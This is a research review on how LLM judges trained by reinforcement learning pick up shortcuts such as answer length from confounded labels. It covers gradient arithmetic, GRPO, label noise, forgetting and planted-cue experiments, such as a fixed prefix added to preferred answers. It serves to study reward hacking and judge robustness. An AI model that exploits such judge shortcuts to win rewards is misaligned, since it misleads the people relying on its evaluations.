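Log-odds are another way of writing a probability, where 0 means 50%, 2 means 88% and 5 means 99.3%. The weight a is how much the judge relies on quality, and b is how much it relies on length. With a = 2 and b = 0, the judge ignores length and picks the better answer 88% of the time. These weights are made up for illustration.

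Let y be +1 if the label marks A as better and −1 if it marks B. A verdict that matches the label earns 1 and any other verdict earns 0, so the average reward is p, the probability of matching the label. Reinforcement learning moves both weights in the direction that raises p. The size of each push is the gradient of the average reward:

push on a = average of p(1 − p)·y·q

push on b = average of p(1 − p)·y·l

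The product y·q is +1 when the label agrees with quality and −1 when it doesn't. The factor p(1 − p) is largest when the judge gives both labels equal probability and close to zero when it gives either label a probability near 1, whether that label is right or wrong.

Now suppose the labels always follow length and agree with quality in 85% of pairs. With a = 2 and b = 0, the factor p(1 − p) is 0.105 on every pair. The push on b is 0.105, and the push on a is 0.105 × (0.85 − 0.15) = 0.073. Both weights grow, so early in training the judge starts to rely more on quality while also learning the shortcut.

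When b reaches 3, the log-odds of matching the label are 5 in the 85% of pairs where quality and length agree, so p(1 − p) is only 0.0066. In the other 15%, length adds 3 to the log-odds and quality subtracts 2, so p is 0.73 and p(1 − p) is 0.197, about 30 times as large. Relying on quality makes the judge less likely to match the label in these pairs. The push on a is now 0.85 × 0.0066 − 0.15 × 0.197, or about −0.024, so training has begun to reduce the judge's reliance on quality.

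The table shows the pushes at several values of b, with a fixed at 2 to make the shortcut's effect easy to see. In the balanced test, the better answer is the longer one in half of the pairs.

| Length weight b | Push on b | Push on a | Push on a with GRPO's division | Accuracy on the balanced test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.105 | 0.073 | 0.227 | 88% |
| 1 | 0.068 | 0.009 | 0.114 | 84% |
| 2 | 0.053 | −0.022 | 0.038 | 74% |
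| 3 | 0.035 | −0.024 | 0.003 | 63% |
| 4 | 0.018 | −0.014 | −0.006 | 56% |

Balanced accuracy drops from 88% to 63% as b rises from 0 to 3, although a hasn't changed. The judge with b = 3 is still right 88% of the time on pairs of equal length, so it hasn't lost its skill, but length can outweigh that skill when the answers differ in length.

If quality and the label always agree, every term in the push on a is positive, so a never falls, but it can stall. With b = 3, the push on a would be 0.0066, about a sixteenth of its value at b = 0, because the judge would already get nearly every label right from length alone.

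### How the training method changes the timing

GRPO divides each advantage by a standard deviation, which is √(p(1 − p)) for large groups, so the factor p(1 − p) in both pushes becomes √(p(1 − p)). Bay and Yearick describe the same effect as maximizing 2·arcsin√p instead of p. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) also finds that GRPO maximizes a rescaled version of the success probability.

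The square root makes conflicting pairs less dominant. At b = 3, each counts about 5 times as much as a pair on which quality and length agree, instead of 30 times. With a = 2, training starts to lower a once b passes 1.2 under plain reward, but only once b passes about 3.2 under GRPO. The division therefore delays unlearning. It may have other drawbacks. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) reports that the same division made models extremely overconfident when they predicted the probabilities of chance outcomes, while models trained without it were well calibrated.

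A scalar reward model with the same two weights would start losing its weight on quality sooner. Under the Bradley-Terry loss, the factor p(1 − p) becomes 1 − p, which is large when the model confidently disagrees with a label. With a = 2 and b = 0, the push on a is 0.85 × 0.119 − 0.15 × 0.881, or about −0.031, so the weight on quality falls from the first step. In reinforcement learning, a judge that confidently disagrees with a label rarely samples the verdict the label favors, so it seldom learns from that verdict.

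### Where the quality weight ends up

Once b is large, the judge is nearly certain on every pair. The factor p(1 − p) is then roughly e^−(b+a) when quality and length agree and e^−(b−a) when they conflict. The push on a therefore reaches zero when

0.85·e^−a = 0.15·e^a

which gives a ≈ 0.87, or 70% accuracy on pairs of equal length. With GRPO's division the exponents are half as large, and the same calculation gives a ≈ 1.73, or 85%. That is exactly the share of labels that agree with quality.

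If a judge starts at a = 2 and b = 0, its quality weight under plain reward first rises to about 2.4 and then declines towards 0.87. Under GRPO it rises to about 2.8 and then declines towards 1.73. So when labels mostly agree with quality, the model predicts a limited loss of skill, possibly after an initial gain.

The predicted decline is worse for other kinds of confounded data. If the labels follow length and correctness is unrelated to both, the weight on quality, a, declines towards zero. If the labels favor the worse answer in nine pairs out of ten, a falls to about −2.2 under GRPO, and the judge picks the better answer in 10% of equal-length pairs. These declines all slow as b grows, so a real training run could end long before a gets close to its limit.

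### What two weights leave out

The two-weight model is given q, but a real judge has to work out which answer is better. It does this using internal features that it also needs for other tasks, and an update that strengthens a preference for length could damage those features. The two-weight model can't represent this damage, so it can't show whether training ever erases a skill.

*Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) compares the internal features of Qwen models after supervised fine-tuning and after reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning added many new features and suppressed a considerable part of the old ones, while reinforcement learning left most of the original structure in place. This suggests that a judge trained by reinforcement learning keeps the features it needs to assess quality. But reinforcement learning may not preserve those features when it rewards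 a shortcut instead of correct decisions.

*On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) separates shortcut learning into two processes, encoding the spurious feature and forgetting the intended one. Earlier layers typically did more of the encoding and later layers more of the forgetting, although this varied with the dataset and architecture. Damage in the later layers would be easier to undo than damage throughout the network, since the features those layers receive as input might survive.

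The model also has no written reasoning. A generative judge could learn to skip checking the arithmetic, or to check it and then argue for the longer answer anyway. GRPO gives every token in a successful verdict the same credit, so it could reinforce either behavior. A prompt that requires the check might restore the skill in the first case, but probably not in the second.

### Easy shortcuts slow the learning of intended features

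Stalling similar to that in the two-weight model is well known in supervised classifiers. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) trained a small network on points that differed along two dimensions. When a slight shift in the points made one dimension enough to separate the classes, the network used only that one. Once a quickly learned feature classifies an example correctly, that example contributes little to further training, so slower features get too little signal.

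Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, measured how large the slowdown is. In one of their tests, the label was the product of ten inputs, each +1 or −1, and the shortcut was the product of four others, which is much easier to learn. The two agreed in 90% of examples. Their analysis assumes that part of the network has already learned to use the shortcut as well as possible. The push towards the intended feature is then its normal size multiplied by

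4λ(1 − λ)

where λ is the share of examples in which the shortcut agrees with the label. The result is 0.36 for 90% agreement and 0.04 for 99%. Even at 99%, their networks eventually learned the intended feature perfectly, given an unlimited supply of fresh examples.

Qiu and colleagues found that some neurons had specialized in the shortcut and others in the intended feature. When the correlation was strong, the shortcut neurons continued to influence the output even after the network had mastered the intended feature. Retraining the last layer on balanced data helped mainly by reducing the weight on the shortcut neurons, which supports using last-layer retraining to test whether a skill is still present but outweighed.

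LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, find a worse outcome for a similar network. The label depends on whether two inputs differ, and a third input is the shortcut. They prove that the network learns the shortcut first, and exponentially fast. If counterexamples to the shortcut are rare enough, the network ends up almost always right when the shortcut agrees with the label and almost always wrong when it doesn't. This happens even with enough data for the network to learn the intended feature if the shortcut were absent.

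When counterexamples make up a fixed share λ of the data, the outcome is more hopeful. (Here λ is the share of disagreement, the reverse of its meaning in the previous formula.) In simulations the intended feature could overtake the shortcut later in training. For a simplified network with one neuron, LaBonte and Muthukumar calculate that the intended feature grows at the rate

2λ(1 − λ)·log((1 − λ)/λ)

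This is about 0.40 when 10% of examples contradict the shortcut, and 0.09 when 1% do. A few more counterexamples can therefore save a lot of training.

All of these networks started without any skill, and in the two studies with formulas the intended feature always predicted the label. They match the case in which a never falls, where the two-weight model also predicts that a shortcut delays the intended feature or stops it from growing. The experiments don't test whether an existing skill declines when the labels contradict it.

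### A shortcut that reinforcement learning did teach

In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) introduced a shortcut during reinforcement learning. They used GRPO to train agents that could search the web or run Python code. The training set had 500 factual questions, for which searching helps, and 500 mathematics problems, for which code helps. In each run, they added an irrelevant cue to every question of one kind, then tested the agents on the same questions with and without the cue.

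One cue was a made-up web-index tag attached to the factual questions. After training, agents searched the web on 40.1% of grade-school mathematics problems with the tag and 0.9% of those without it. Before training, they had hardly ever searched on these problems.

The effects on accuracy differed between cues. When the cue was an instruction about formatting the final answer, training raised accuracy on the grade-school problems from 90.0% to 93.4% without the cue but lowered it from 89.0% to 81.6% with the cue. The agents had become slightly better at mathematics, but the cue set off a habit that interfered. A test that always included the cue would have made this look like a loss of skill. With the web-index tag, accuracy fell from 86.6% to 83.0% with the cue and from 90.0% to 84.4% without it. Because accuracy fell even without the cue, an interfering habit can't explain all of the decline.

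The shortcut formed only where the agents were learning to use the tool. Their accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75% in 30 steps. On the harder mathematics problems in the training set, their accuracy stayed between 45% and 50%, and code-related cues attached to those problems had little effect. Yang and colleagues conclude that competence makes shortcuts more likely. That would put capable judges at greater risk, because they earn frequent rewards from the start. However, the agents were choosing tools rather than comparing answers, and the cue was a tag in the prompt, whereas length is a property of the answers themselves.

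### Wrong labels and random errors

When labels based on length contradict correctness, training rewards the judge for wrong verdicts. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, studied an extreme version of this with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model that solves mathematics problems. They took a dataset of the model's own supposedly wrong answers and removed the 16.4% of examples that their checks flagged, mostly because the answers were right. They then used GRPO to reward the model for giving the wrong answers to the remaining 12,769 problems.

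When the labels were its own mistakes, which it already tended to produce, the model earned 149% more reward on average than when it was trained on correct answers. The entropy of its outputs, a measure of how varied they are, was 9% lower on average. Zhu and Kang call this a confirmation bias loop, in which training rewards errors that the model already makes and the model then explores fewer alternatives. A judge with a slight preference for long answers could go through the same loop if its labels also favored long answers.

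Accuracy was 8 to 10 points lower than after training on correct answers, mostly because the model missed the improvement that correct answers produced. With a single attempt per problem, it did slightly better than the starting model. With several attempts, it scored up to 6.1 points lower, so the range of problems it could solve had narrowed somewhat. Training on random integers from 1 to 1,000 as labels did far more damage. Accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below the starting model's, even though Zhu and Kang stopped training early.

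Errors in labels matter less if nothing predicts them. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, model GRPO with a grader that makes mistakes at random, and find that the direction of learning depends on a single number:

J = chance that a right answer earns the reward − chance that a wrong answer does

If J is positive, training reaches the same result as it would with perfect rewards, but more slowly; if J is negative, the model comes to give mostly wrong answers. In experiments with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on Python programming tasks, accuracy on new problems rose during training when J was positive and fell when it was negative.

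For labels that agree with quality 85% of the time, J is 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.7, which predicts healthy learning. The two-weight model gives the same answer if the errors are random. Length then predicts nothing, b stays at zero, and the push on a is 0.7 × p(1 − p), which is always positive. But if the error rate is the same and all the wrong labels favor the longer answer, the judge can tell from length where the labels depart from quality, and a eventually falls.

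Attempts to correct for reward errors have also worked better when the errors were random. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) randomly rewarded 10% of wrong answers and withheld the reward from 20% of right ones. Adjusting the training for these rates brought the results close to those with clean rewards. Zhu and Kang tried one of these adjustments on human errors in a dataset for translating questions into database queries. They had found and corrected mistakes in 372 of its 600 examples. Models trained on the uncorrected examples were 5.7 to 12.1 points less accurate than those trained on the corrected ones, and the adjustment didn't reliably help. Confounded preference labels are probably more like these human errors than random ones, because people make mistakes for reasons that a model can learn.

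### Rewards that carry no information

When the reward is a coin flip, it pushes neither weight up or down on average, so any lasting change must come from chance or from other parts of the algorithm. These runs are a useful control because they show how much a model can change when the reward carries no information.

Reinforcement learning can change a model's existing skill a lot, even when the reward is random. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) trained several models on mathematics with coin-flip rewards. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model, which had learned from the outputs of a stronger reasoning model, improved from 65.6% to 76.6% on a standard test within 100 steps. That run did not use clipping, and performance collapsed around step 150 when the updates became too large.

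Clipping made a Qwen model's outputs less varied (lower in entropy), but Chen and colleagues found that it gave the model no useful learning signal. Accuracy could improve whether outputs became more or less varied. Strong models working on easy problems were most likely to improve, while a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model improved little on harder competition problems. So the lower entropy that Zhu and Kang measured can't by itself explain the lower accuracy.

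The effect of training also depends on the range of prompts. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) compares training with random rewards on 100 mathematics prompts and on 10,000 varied prompts. A model that already tended to give correct answers could improve with the mathematics prompts, but with the varied prompts, outputs became more random and general capabilities declined. Judge training combines a narrow task with varied subject matter, so it's unclear which result applies.

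An experiment on a confounded judge needs a second judge trained on random labels for comparison. If both judges lost five points on unrelated tasks, the shortcut would not be responsible for the loss.

### How often a behavior has to succeed

The two-weight model averages every update over all possible verdicts, so learning is smooth. Real training uses a limited number of samples, and a verdict that the judge never produces can't earn a reward. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) studied this with small language models trained from scratch on text puzzles. In these puzzles, a familiar tool, such as a key for a chest, usually works, but after several failures it is better to switch to another tool.

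When switching was rare at the start, most runs learned it either for all nine of the tested rules or for none. The best predictor of whether a run learned to switch was the number of groups expected to contain at least one successful switch. The chance of learning was 10% with about 10 such groups, 50% with about 35, and 90% with about 80. Where switching was too rare for any run to learn it, training reduced the probability of switching by a quarter to a half, because the familiar tool kept earning rewards. Dividing advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, as standard GRPO does, raised the number of groups needed by about half. Clay and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they rewarded models for producing a particular film quotation. A model that started with a 3.5% chance of producing it learned to do so after a delay, and one that started at 0.5% never did.

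A shortcut also has to appear in enough sampled groups before the judge learns it, but for a typical judge this would happen quickly. The judge with a = 2 and b = 0 picks the longer, worse answer in 12% of its verdicts on conflicting pairs, so about 64% of groups of eight would contain at least one such verdict. If 15% of the training pairs conflict, around 370 pairs would supply the threshold of 35 such groups. A judge that was right 98% of the time on conflicting pairs would need about 1,560. The threshold comes from one puzzle world and may be quite different for judges, but preference datasets often contain ten thousand pairs or more, so a strong judge would probably still learn the shortcut, only later than a weak one.

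The hurdle also affects attempts to restore a skill. Suppose training has left the judge with a = 2 and b = 7. It still gets 88% of equal-length pairs right, but when the longer answer is worse, it picks the better one only 0.7% of the time. If developers now apply reinforcement learning with correct labels to these conflicting pairs, only about 5% of groups of eight sampled verdicts will contain a correct one to reinforce. Supervised training on the same pairs would produce updates about 150 times as large as plain reward would, because its gradient is scaled by 1 − p instead of p(1 − p). A researcher who tried only reinforcement learning could see almost no recovery and conclude that the skill was gone, even though the judge had kept all of it.

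## What happens to judges trained on narrow but sound data

A judge can get worse at judging even when all its training labels are correct. If all its training pairs are mathematics problems in one prompt format, it may get better on those and worse on chat answers, or start ignoring prompts that ask for something different. That would be ordinary forgetting or overfitting. Researchers who suspect that confounded labels have damaged a judge first need to know how large this ordinary loss is.

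Measuring a loss of general ability requires a baseline, which is the same model's score on the same test before any judge training. A judge that scores 50% after training has lost 20 points if it started at 70%, but gained 10 if it started at 40%. Some of the best-known results lack this baseline.

### Early judges that behaved like classifiers

The first widely used open judges were models with 7 or 13 billion parameters, trained by supervised fine-tuning. Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024) tested four of them in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*. JudgeLM and PandaLM were trained to compare two answers, Prometheus to grade a single answer, and Auto-J to do both. On its own test set, each judge came fairly close to GPT-4 or beat it.

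Prometheus did much worse when the format changed. On its own test, its grades correlated at 0.86 with the reference grades, compared with 0.74 for GPT-4. On JudgeLM's test, which requires a choice between two answers, it was right only 24.6% of the time. When Huang and colleagues had it grade the two answers separately and then compared the grades, accuracy rose to 54.2%. This recovery test shows that at least some of the missing ability was still there.

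JudgeLM and PandaLM also kept to their usual output format when prompted to write their reasoning before the verdict. On the adversarial parts of LLMBar, where the worse answer looks better, the four judges scored between 17% and 47%, below the 50% expected from guessing. GPT-4 scored between 64% and 77%.

Huang and colleagues trained DeBERTa, a language model about 20 times smaller than the judges, as a plain classifier on the same data. It scored 81.3% on JudgeLM's test, against 82.4% for JudgeLM, and 72.3% on PandaLM's test, against 69.0% for PandaLM. They concluded that fine-tuning on one task with one prompt had turned the judges into task-specific classifiers that had lost their general ability to follow instructions.

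The evidence that these judges are narrow is good, but the evidence that training made them lose ability is weaker. They were compared with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and there are no scores for the LLaMA and Vicuna models they were trained from, which might have done no better on the unfamiliar formats. Mukherjee and Sitaram found that open models often do badly on LLMBar's adversarial pairs anyway. Auto-J's accuracy on a safety test rose from 71.8% to 86.9% when the prompt asked specifically about safety, which counts against a complete loss of instruction following, although similar changes made little difference on four other tests. GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 supplied the labels for three of the judges, so those judges may have learned some shortcuts from the labels.

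Later judges start from stronger models, usually write out their reasoning, and are often trained by reinforcement learning. Later studies also report the untrained model's score more often.

### New answers and new questions

Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, used very reliable labels, based on mathematics problems with known solutions. They paired a correct answer with an incorrect one from the same model, so a judge couldn't succeed by recognizing which model wrote what. They trained three models of 8 to 24 billion parameters on judgments written by GPT-4o, using supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimization (DPO) or both. DPO makes good outputs more probable relative to bad ones without sampling new outputs during training. As on JudgeBench, a judge solved a pair only if it picked the correct answer in both orders, so guessing would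 score 25%.

One set of answers came from older, weaker models and another from newer, stronger ones. The table shows how Mistral-24B did on questions not in its training data.

| Mistral-24B | Older answers | Newer answers |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 40.8% | 38.0% |
| DPO on older answers | 68.6% | 65.4% |
| DPO on newer answers | 66.3% | 69.7% |
| DPO on older answers, then on newer ones | 66.8% | 66.1% |

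Across all nine combinations of model and method, judges trained on older answers did worse on newer ones, by 0.9 to 6.2 points. The untrained models also did worse on the newer answers. The average drop was 3.5 points before training and 3.6 points after it, so the newer answers seem to be harder for any model to judge. Singh and colleagues instead take the trained judges' drop as evidence that judges are not future-proof. Training on newer answers raised scores on them by 0.3 to 7.6 points and lowered scores on older ones by at most 3.3 points.

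The last row of the table is the closest to a standard test of forgetting, since the judge learned one set of answers and then another. Its accuracy on the older answers fell by 1.7 points, or by 4.1 points in a second run with a weaker constraint keeping the model near its starting point. Both losses are small next to the 28 points gained in the first round of training. The paper claims that continued training narrows the gap between older and newer answers, but for Mistral-24B, most of the narrowing came from doing worse on the older answers.

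New questions affected accuracy more than new answers did. After DPO on newer answers, Mistral-24B solved 79.1% of pairs whose questions had appeared in training with different answers, but only 69.7% of pairs with new questions. The untrained model scored about 38% on both sets, so the questions were equally hard and the gap must come from training. The judge had presumably memorized something about the training questions, perhaps their solutions. This is overfitting, but the judge still scored about 32 points higher on new questions than the untrained model did.

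Singh and colleagues trained their judges without reinforcement learning, and every trained judge beat its untrained version on every test, both in mathematics and in a second set of experiments on multiple-choice questions from many subjects. However, they tested the mathematics judges only on mathematics. The results show that sound labels improve a generative judge on the task it practices, but not what happens to its other skills.

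### The same skill in a new format

Image judges show the clearest loss. In *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Enhanced Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wu, Kan and colleagues (2026) trained two judges from a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on six datasets, one by supervised fine-tuning and the other by GRPO. Each task was a yes-or-no question about one image, such as whether it was safe or matched a description. They then tested both judges on MJ-Bench, where the judge has to choose the better of two images.

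The scores below are macro-F1, the average of an accuracy-like score for each possible verdict, so common verdicts count no more than rare ones. Guessing at random between two equally common verdicts scores about 50.

| Task | Format | Untrained | Supervised | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety (UnsafeBench) | One image, as in training | 72.78 | 89.49 | 85.22 |
| Safety (MJ-Bench) | Two images, new | 73.07 | 49.40 | 82.23 |
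| Match with text (SeeTRUE) | One image, as in training | 80.01 | 82.32 | 83.67 |
| Match with text (MJ-Bench) | Two images, new | 59.41 | 55.82 | 60.59 |

The supervised judge was the best of the three at judging the safety of single images, but it did no better than guessing when given two. The untrained model did reasonably well on the same two-image task, so the loss is real and large. The ability was probably not erased, because a judge that scores 89.49 on single images can still identify unsafe content well. The simplest recovery test would be to show the judge the two images separately and compare its confidence that each is safe, much as Huang and colleagues did with Prometheus. Wu and colleagues do not report a recovery test.

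They attribute the difference to reinforcement learning, which they say teaches a judge the logic of evaluation instead of surface patterns. But the two judges also had different prompts. The supervised training prompts asked for a single word and forbade any explanation, while the reinforcement learning prompts required reasoning before the verdict. A judge that has practiced writing only "Safe" or "Unsafe" has practiced little that would help it answer a different question, while one that first describes what it sees can describe two images in the same way. The experiment can't separate the effect of the reasoning from that of the training algorithm.

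The drop was also much larger for safety (23.7 points) than for matching text (3.6 points). Both tasks involved the same change from one image to two, so the format change alone doesn't determine the size of the drop.

### Supervised training that did no harm

Text judges are a useful check because, in this case, supervised training on bare verdicts did not cause a loss of general evaluation ability. In *JudgePanel*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had several strong models discuss pairs of chat answers that people had already compared, and kept about 8,500 discussions that reached the same verdict as the human label. They then trained Qwen3-14B to write such a discussion by itself, first by supervised fine-tuning and then by reinforcement learning with separate rewards for the verdict, discussion quality, efficiency and format.

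| Qwen3-14B | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 86.2% | 72.3% |
| Supervised, verdicts only | 87.8% | 76.3% |
| Supervised, panel discussions | 89.5% | 83.8% |
| Panel discussions, then GRPO with fixed reward weights | 87.5% | 84.0% |
| Panel discussions, then the full JudgePanel method | 91.3% | 87.5% |

Neither benchmark shares prompts with the training data, and every version beat the untrained model on both. Even the judge that learned only from verdicts improved slightly. Unlike the image judge, it was trained and tested on the same basic task, choosing between two answers.

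Plain GRPO, however, lowered the judge's RewardBench score by 2 points compared with the supervised model it started from. When Qian and colleagues normalized each reward separately before adding them together, and gave more weight to rewards that lagged behind their targets, the judge scored almost 2 points above the supervised model. The labels and the model were unchanged, so whether reinforcement learning helped on that benchmark depended on the design of the reward.

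*JudgePanel* also compares a broader set of published judges, grouped by how their developers trained them. Qian and colleagues conclude from this comparison that reinforcement learning is insufficient without good supervised training first. JudgeLRM-7B, trained only by reinforcement learning, scored 76.3% on RewardBench, while ArmoRM-8B, a supervised reward model, scored 88.4%. On JudgeBench, though, both scored 55.8%. The judges differ in their starting models and data as well as their training, and the table doesn't pair each judge with its own untrained version. The comparison can help a developer choose a judge, but it is weak evidence of what either method does to an existing skill.

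J4R is better evidence that reinforcement learning on a narrow range of data need not reduce accuracy elsewhere. It was trained only on mathematics and logical reading, but its average score rose on JudgeBench, which also covers general knowledge and coding. The average could still hide a decline in one of those two areas.

### Training on written explanations

A verdict label doesn't show which criterion decided the preference. Hong, Yu and colleagues (2026) tried to supply that information in *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation*, using HelpSteer3, in which human annotators explain each preference in a sentence or two. The judge writes an evaluation without seeing the explanation. A slowly updated copy of the judge, which does see the explanation, then assigns probabilities to each next word in that evaluation, and training moves the judge's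 probabilities toward the copy's. As in reinforcement learning, the judge learns from text it has just written, but it receives no reward for its verdict.

They compared this self-distillation with Dr. GRPO, a version of the reinforcement learning method GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, on RM-Bench and RewardBench 2. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the overall averages were almost the same, at 80.2% for self-distillation and 80.3% for Dr. GRPO. But on RewardBench 2, self-distillation did better on factuality (78.5% against 71.8%), while Dr. GRPO did better on mathematics (87.4% against 81.4%).

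The tables have no scores for the untrained models, so these gaps could mean that reinforcement learning weakened the judge on factuality and self-distillation weakened it on mathematics, or equally that the judges gained by different amounts. When Lai and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on verdicts from the same dataset, its accuracy on RewardBench 2 hardly changed. That makes a large overall loss from reinforcement learning on this dataset less likely, but it doesn't rule out a loss on factuality in a different model. The two methods also used different learning rates, with self-distillation's five times as high at this model size.

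Hong and colleagues improved self-distillation by leaving out the 70% of positions in each evaluation where seeing the explanation made the copy most certain of the next word relative to the judge. The overall average rose to 82.5%, compared with 79.6% when a random 70% was left out, so training on fewer words was not enough by itself. They interpret this to mean that learning from a very certain copy leads the judge to repeat one phrase for a criterion, while learning from a less certain one keeps several suitable criteria available.

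In support of this, the improved self-distilled judge mentioned more distinct criteria than the ordinary one. Considering fewer criteria could affect a judge's general ability to evaluate, because it can't apply a criterion it no longer considers. But the comparison covers only these two judges, so it doesn't show whether either used fewer criteria than the untrained model.

### A skill that depends on one word

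General training can also change how a model judges, even when it doesn't target judging. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) followed two families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, from their base versions through the ordinary stages of chat training. They gave every version pairs of short stories and measured the probability that it would choose A or B. Their baseline is unusually complete because they tested the base models in the same way.

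Before the models' tastes were studied, each model was tested on whether it preferred a story to the same words in random order. Asked which was "more creative", OLMo-2's base model chose the real story in 95% of pairs and Zephyr's in 88%. OLMo-2's three post-trained versions scored 47% to 48%, mostly because they answered "A" whichever story came first. The final version of Zephyr also relied heavily on position and scored 40%. Zephyr's supervised version scored 13%, so it usually preferred the scrambled words.

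When Nik Khah and Bahreini asked which story was "better", every version passed, with scores from 88% to 100%. Changing "creative" to "better" in the prompt brought the skill back, so training had hidden it without erasing it. A researcher who tested only the "creative" prompt would have seen a drop from 95% to 47% and might have called it catastrophic forgetting.

The problem appeared with supervised fine-tuning in both families. OLMo-2's score did not change in its final stage, which added reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Training also unintentionally changed how the models responded to length. After training, both families favored longer stories more strongly when asked about creativity. When asked which story was better, Zephyr again favored longer ones, but OLMo-2 moved toward shorter ones.

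Scrambled text is an extreme test, and the trained models' choices did vary with the content on pairs of real stories. The models were also small and were trained on general chat rather than judging. Still, the result is a good reason to test a judge with more than one wording before deciding that it has lost a skill.

### Supervised training compared with reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning did better in the image experiment, the only controlled comparison with a large loss. One possible explanation, known as RL's Razor, is that reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to the starting model. Practice at written reasoning could explain the result just as well.

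The text judges' results make it unlikely that supervised training is harmful in itself. Supervised judges improved on their starting models in both *JudgePanel* and the shelf-life experiments, and in *JudgePanel* they did so even without written reasoning. These judges were tested in the same basic format they were trained in, and they were trained at lower learning rates than the image judge. To find the cause of the image judge's loss of ability, researchers would have to train four judges on the same data, using each training method with and without written reasoning, and test each judge in both the old and the new format.

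No result with an untrained baseline shows that reinforcement learning on sound labels lowers a judge's overall accuracy on unfamiliar tests. The tests were fairly close to the training tasks, and few of the studies report enough detail to rule out losses in single areas. Even so, if a judge trained by reinforcement learning on length-biased labels scored 10 points below its untrained version on similar tests, the narrowness of the data would be an unlikely explanation. This inference holds only if the prompt and answer format are the same before and after training, because a change of format or wording alone can cause a larger drop.

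## What happens to judges trained on confounded or corrupted data

Most of the studies of sound labels used generative judges, but almost all the evidence on faulty labels comes from scalar reward models trained with supervision. No published study appears to train a judge by reinforcement learning on data with a known shortcut, test it on general benchmarks, and also vary the learning rate.

Two studies use a similar training method, but neither has labels that reward a planted shortcut. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) applies GRPO to preference pairs with added bias cues, but the labels still follow quality, so the judge learns not to rely on the cues. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) plants no shortcut. It uses GRPO to train judges on the preferences of one "gold-standard" judge and tests them on 738 examples from the same data mixture.

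Planting a confound in preference data would be easy. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) does this for reward models by adding the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to the start of 80% of the preferred answers and 20% of the rejected ones in a human preference dataset. If the phrase is added to each answer independently, it appears in only one of the two answers in 68% of pairs, and in 94% of those it marks the preferred answer. In the test pairs, it appears in 30% of both preferred and rejected answers, so it doesn't predict which answer is preferred. Repeating this design with a generative judge trained with GRPO at several learning rates would answer much of the question directly.

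### Random errors, and what a reward model has to lose

Random label errors provide a baseline. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) describes reward models trained for five passes over data with some random labels. Their score on RewardBench was 84.3% with clean labels, 80.4% with a quarter of the labels random, 75.7% with half random, and 53.2% with all random. A random label is right about half the time, so when half the labels were random, roughly a quarter of all labels favored the wrong answer, and the score fell by less than 9 points. This is consistent with Rad and colleagues' analysis of GRPO, in which random errors slow learning without reversing it.

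The score of 53.2% is near chance probably because the model never learned to judge, rather than because of catastrophic forgetting. A scalar reward model usually starts with a random output layer, so it can't judge anything until it has been trained. Most experiments on scalar reward models therefore show how well a judging skill forms under faulty labels, not how well an existing skill survives them. To test survival, researchers need either a generative judge, which can give verdicts before any training, or a reward model that has already learned from good data.

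### A shortcut that agrees with the right answer

*Beyond Scalar Reward Model* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports the closest test of a generative judge. The judge, Con-J, starts as Qwen2-7B-Instruct. For each preference pair, the starting model writes eight judgments, each giving reasons and then a verdict. It also writes one judgment after a correct hint about which answer is better and one after an incorrect hint, which helps to produce both correct and incorrect verdicts. Ye and colleagues then use DPO to train the judge to favor the judgments whose verdicts match the label.

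Training on ordinary labels raised the judge's accuracy on mathematics pairs from 63.4% to 85.0%. A scalar reward model built from the same language model reached 84.8%.

Ye and colleagues planted a shortcut in a growing share of mathematics pairs in which the preferred answer was right and the other was wrong. In one version, GPT-4o rewrote the right answer in everyday language and the wrong one in formal mathematical language. In the other, it lengthened the right answer with a numbered summary that added no information. The shortcut therefore always matched correctness in the altered pairs, as in the aligned case of confounding.

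One study trained Con-J, a judge that gives reasons with its verdict, along with a verdict-only version of Con-J and a scalar reward model. When every training pair contained a shortcut, such as a format or length cue, all three models matched more than 99% of the training labels. Con-J did better than the scalar model after training on biased data. On a test that reversed the cue, the verdict-only version fell significantly behind Con-J once more than 20% of the training pairs had the format cue, or more than 33% had the length cue. On unaltered pairs, the two versions of Con-J did about equally well.

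If writing reasons had preserved the ability to find the right answer, Con-J should also have done better on the unaltered pairs. It was ahead only when the cue favored the wrong answer, so the reasons probably reduced the influence of the shortcut. This suggests that the version without reasons still had the skill, but the shortcut outweighed it. The unaltered pairs were all mathematics problems, though, so the experiment doesn't show what happened to general evaluative ability.

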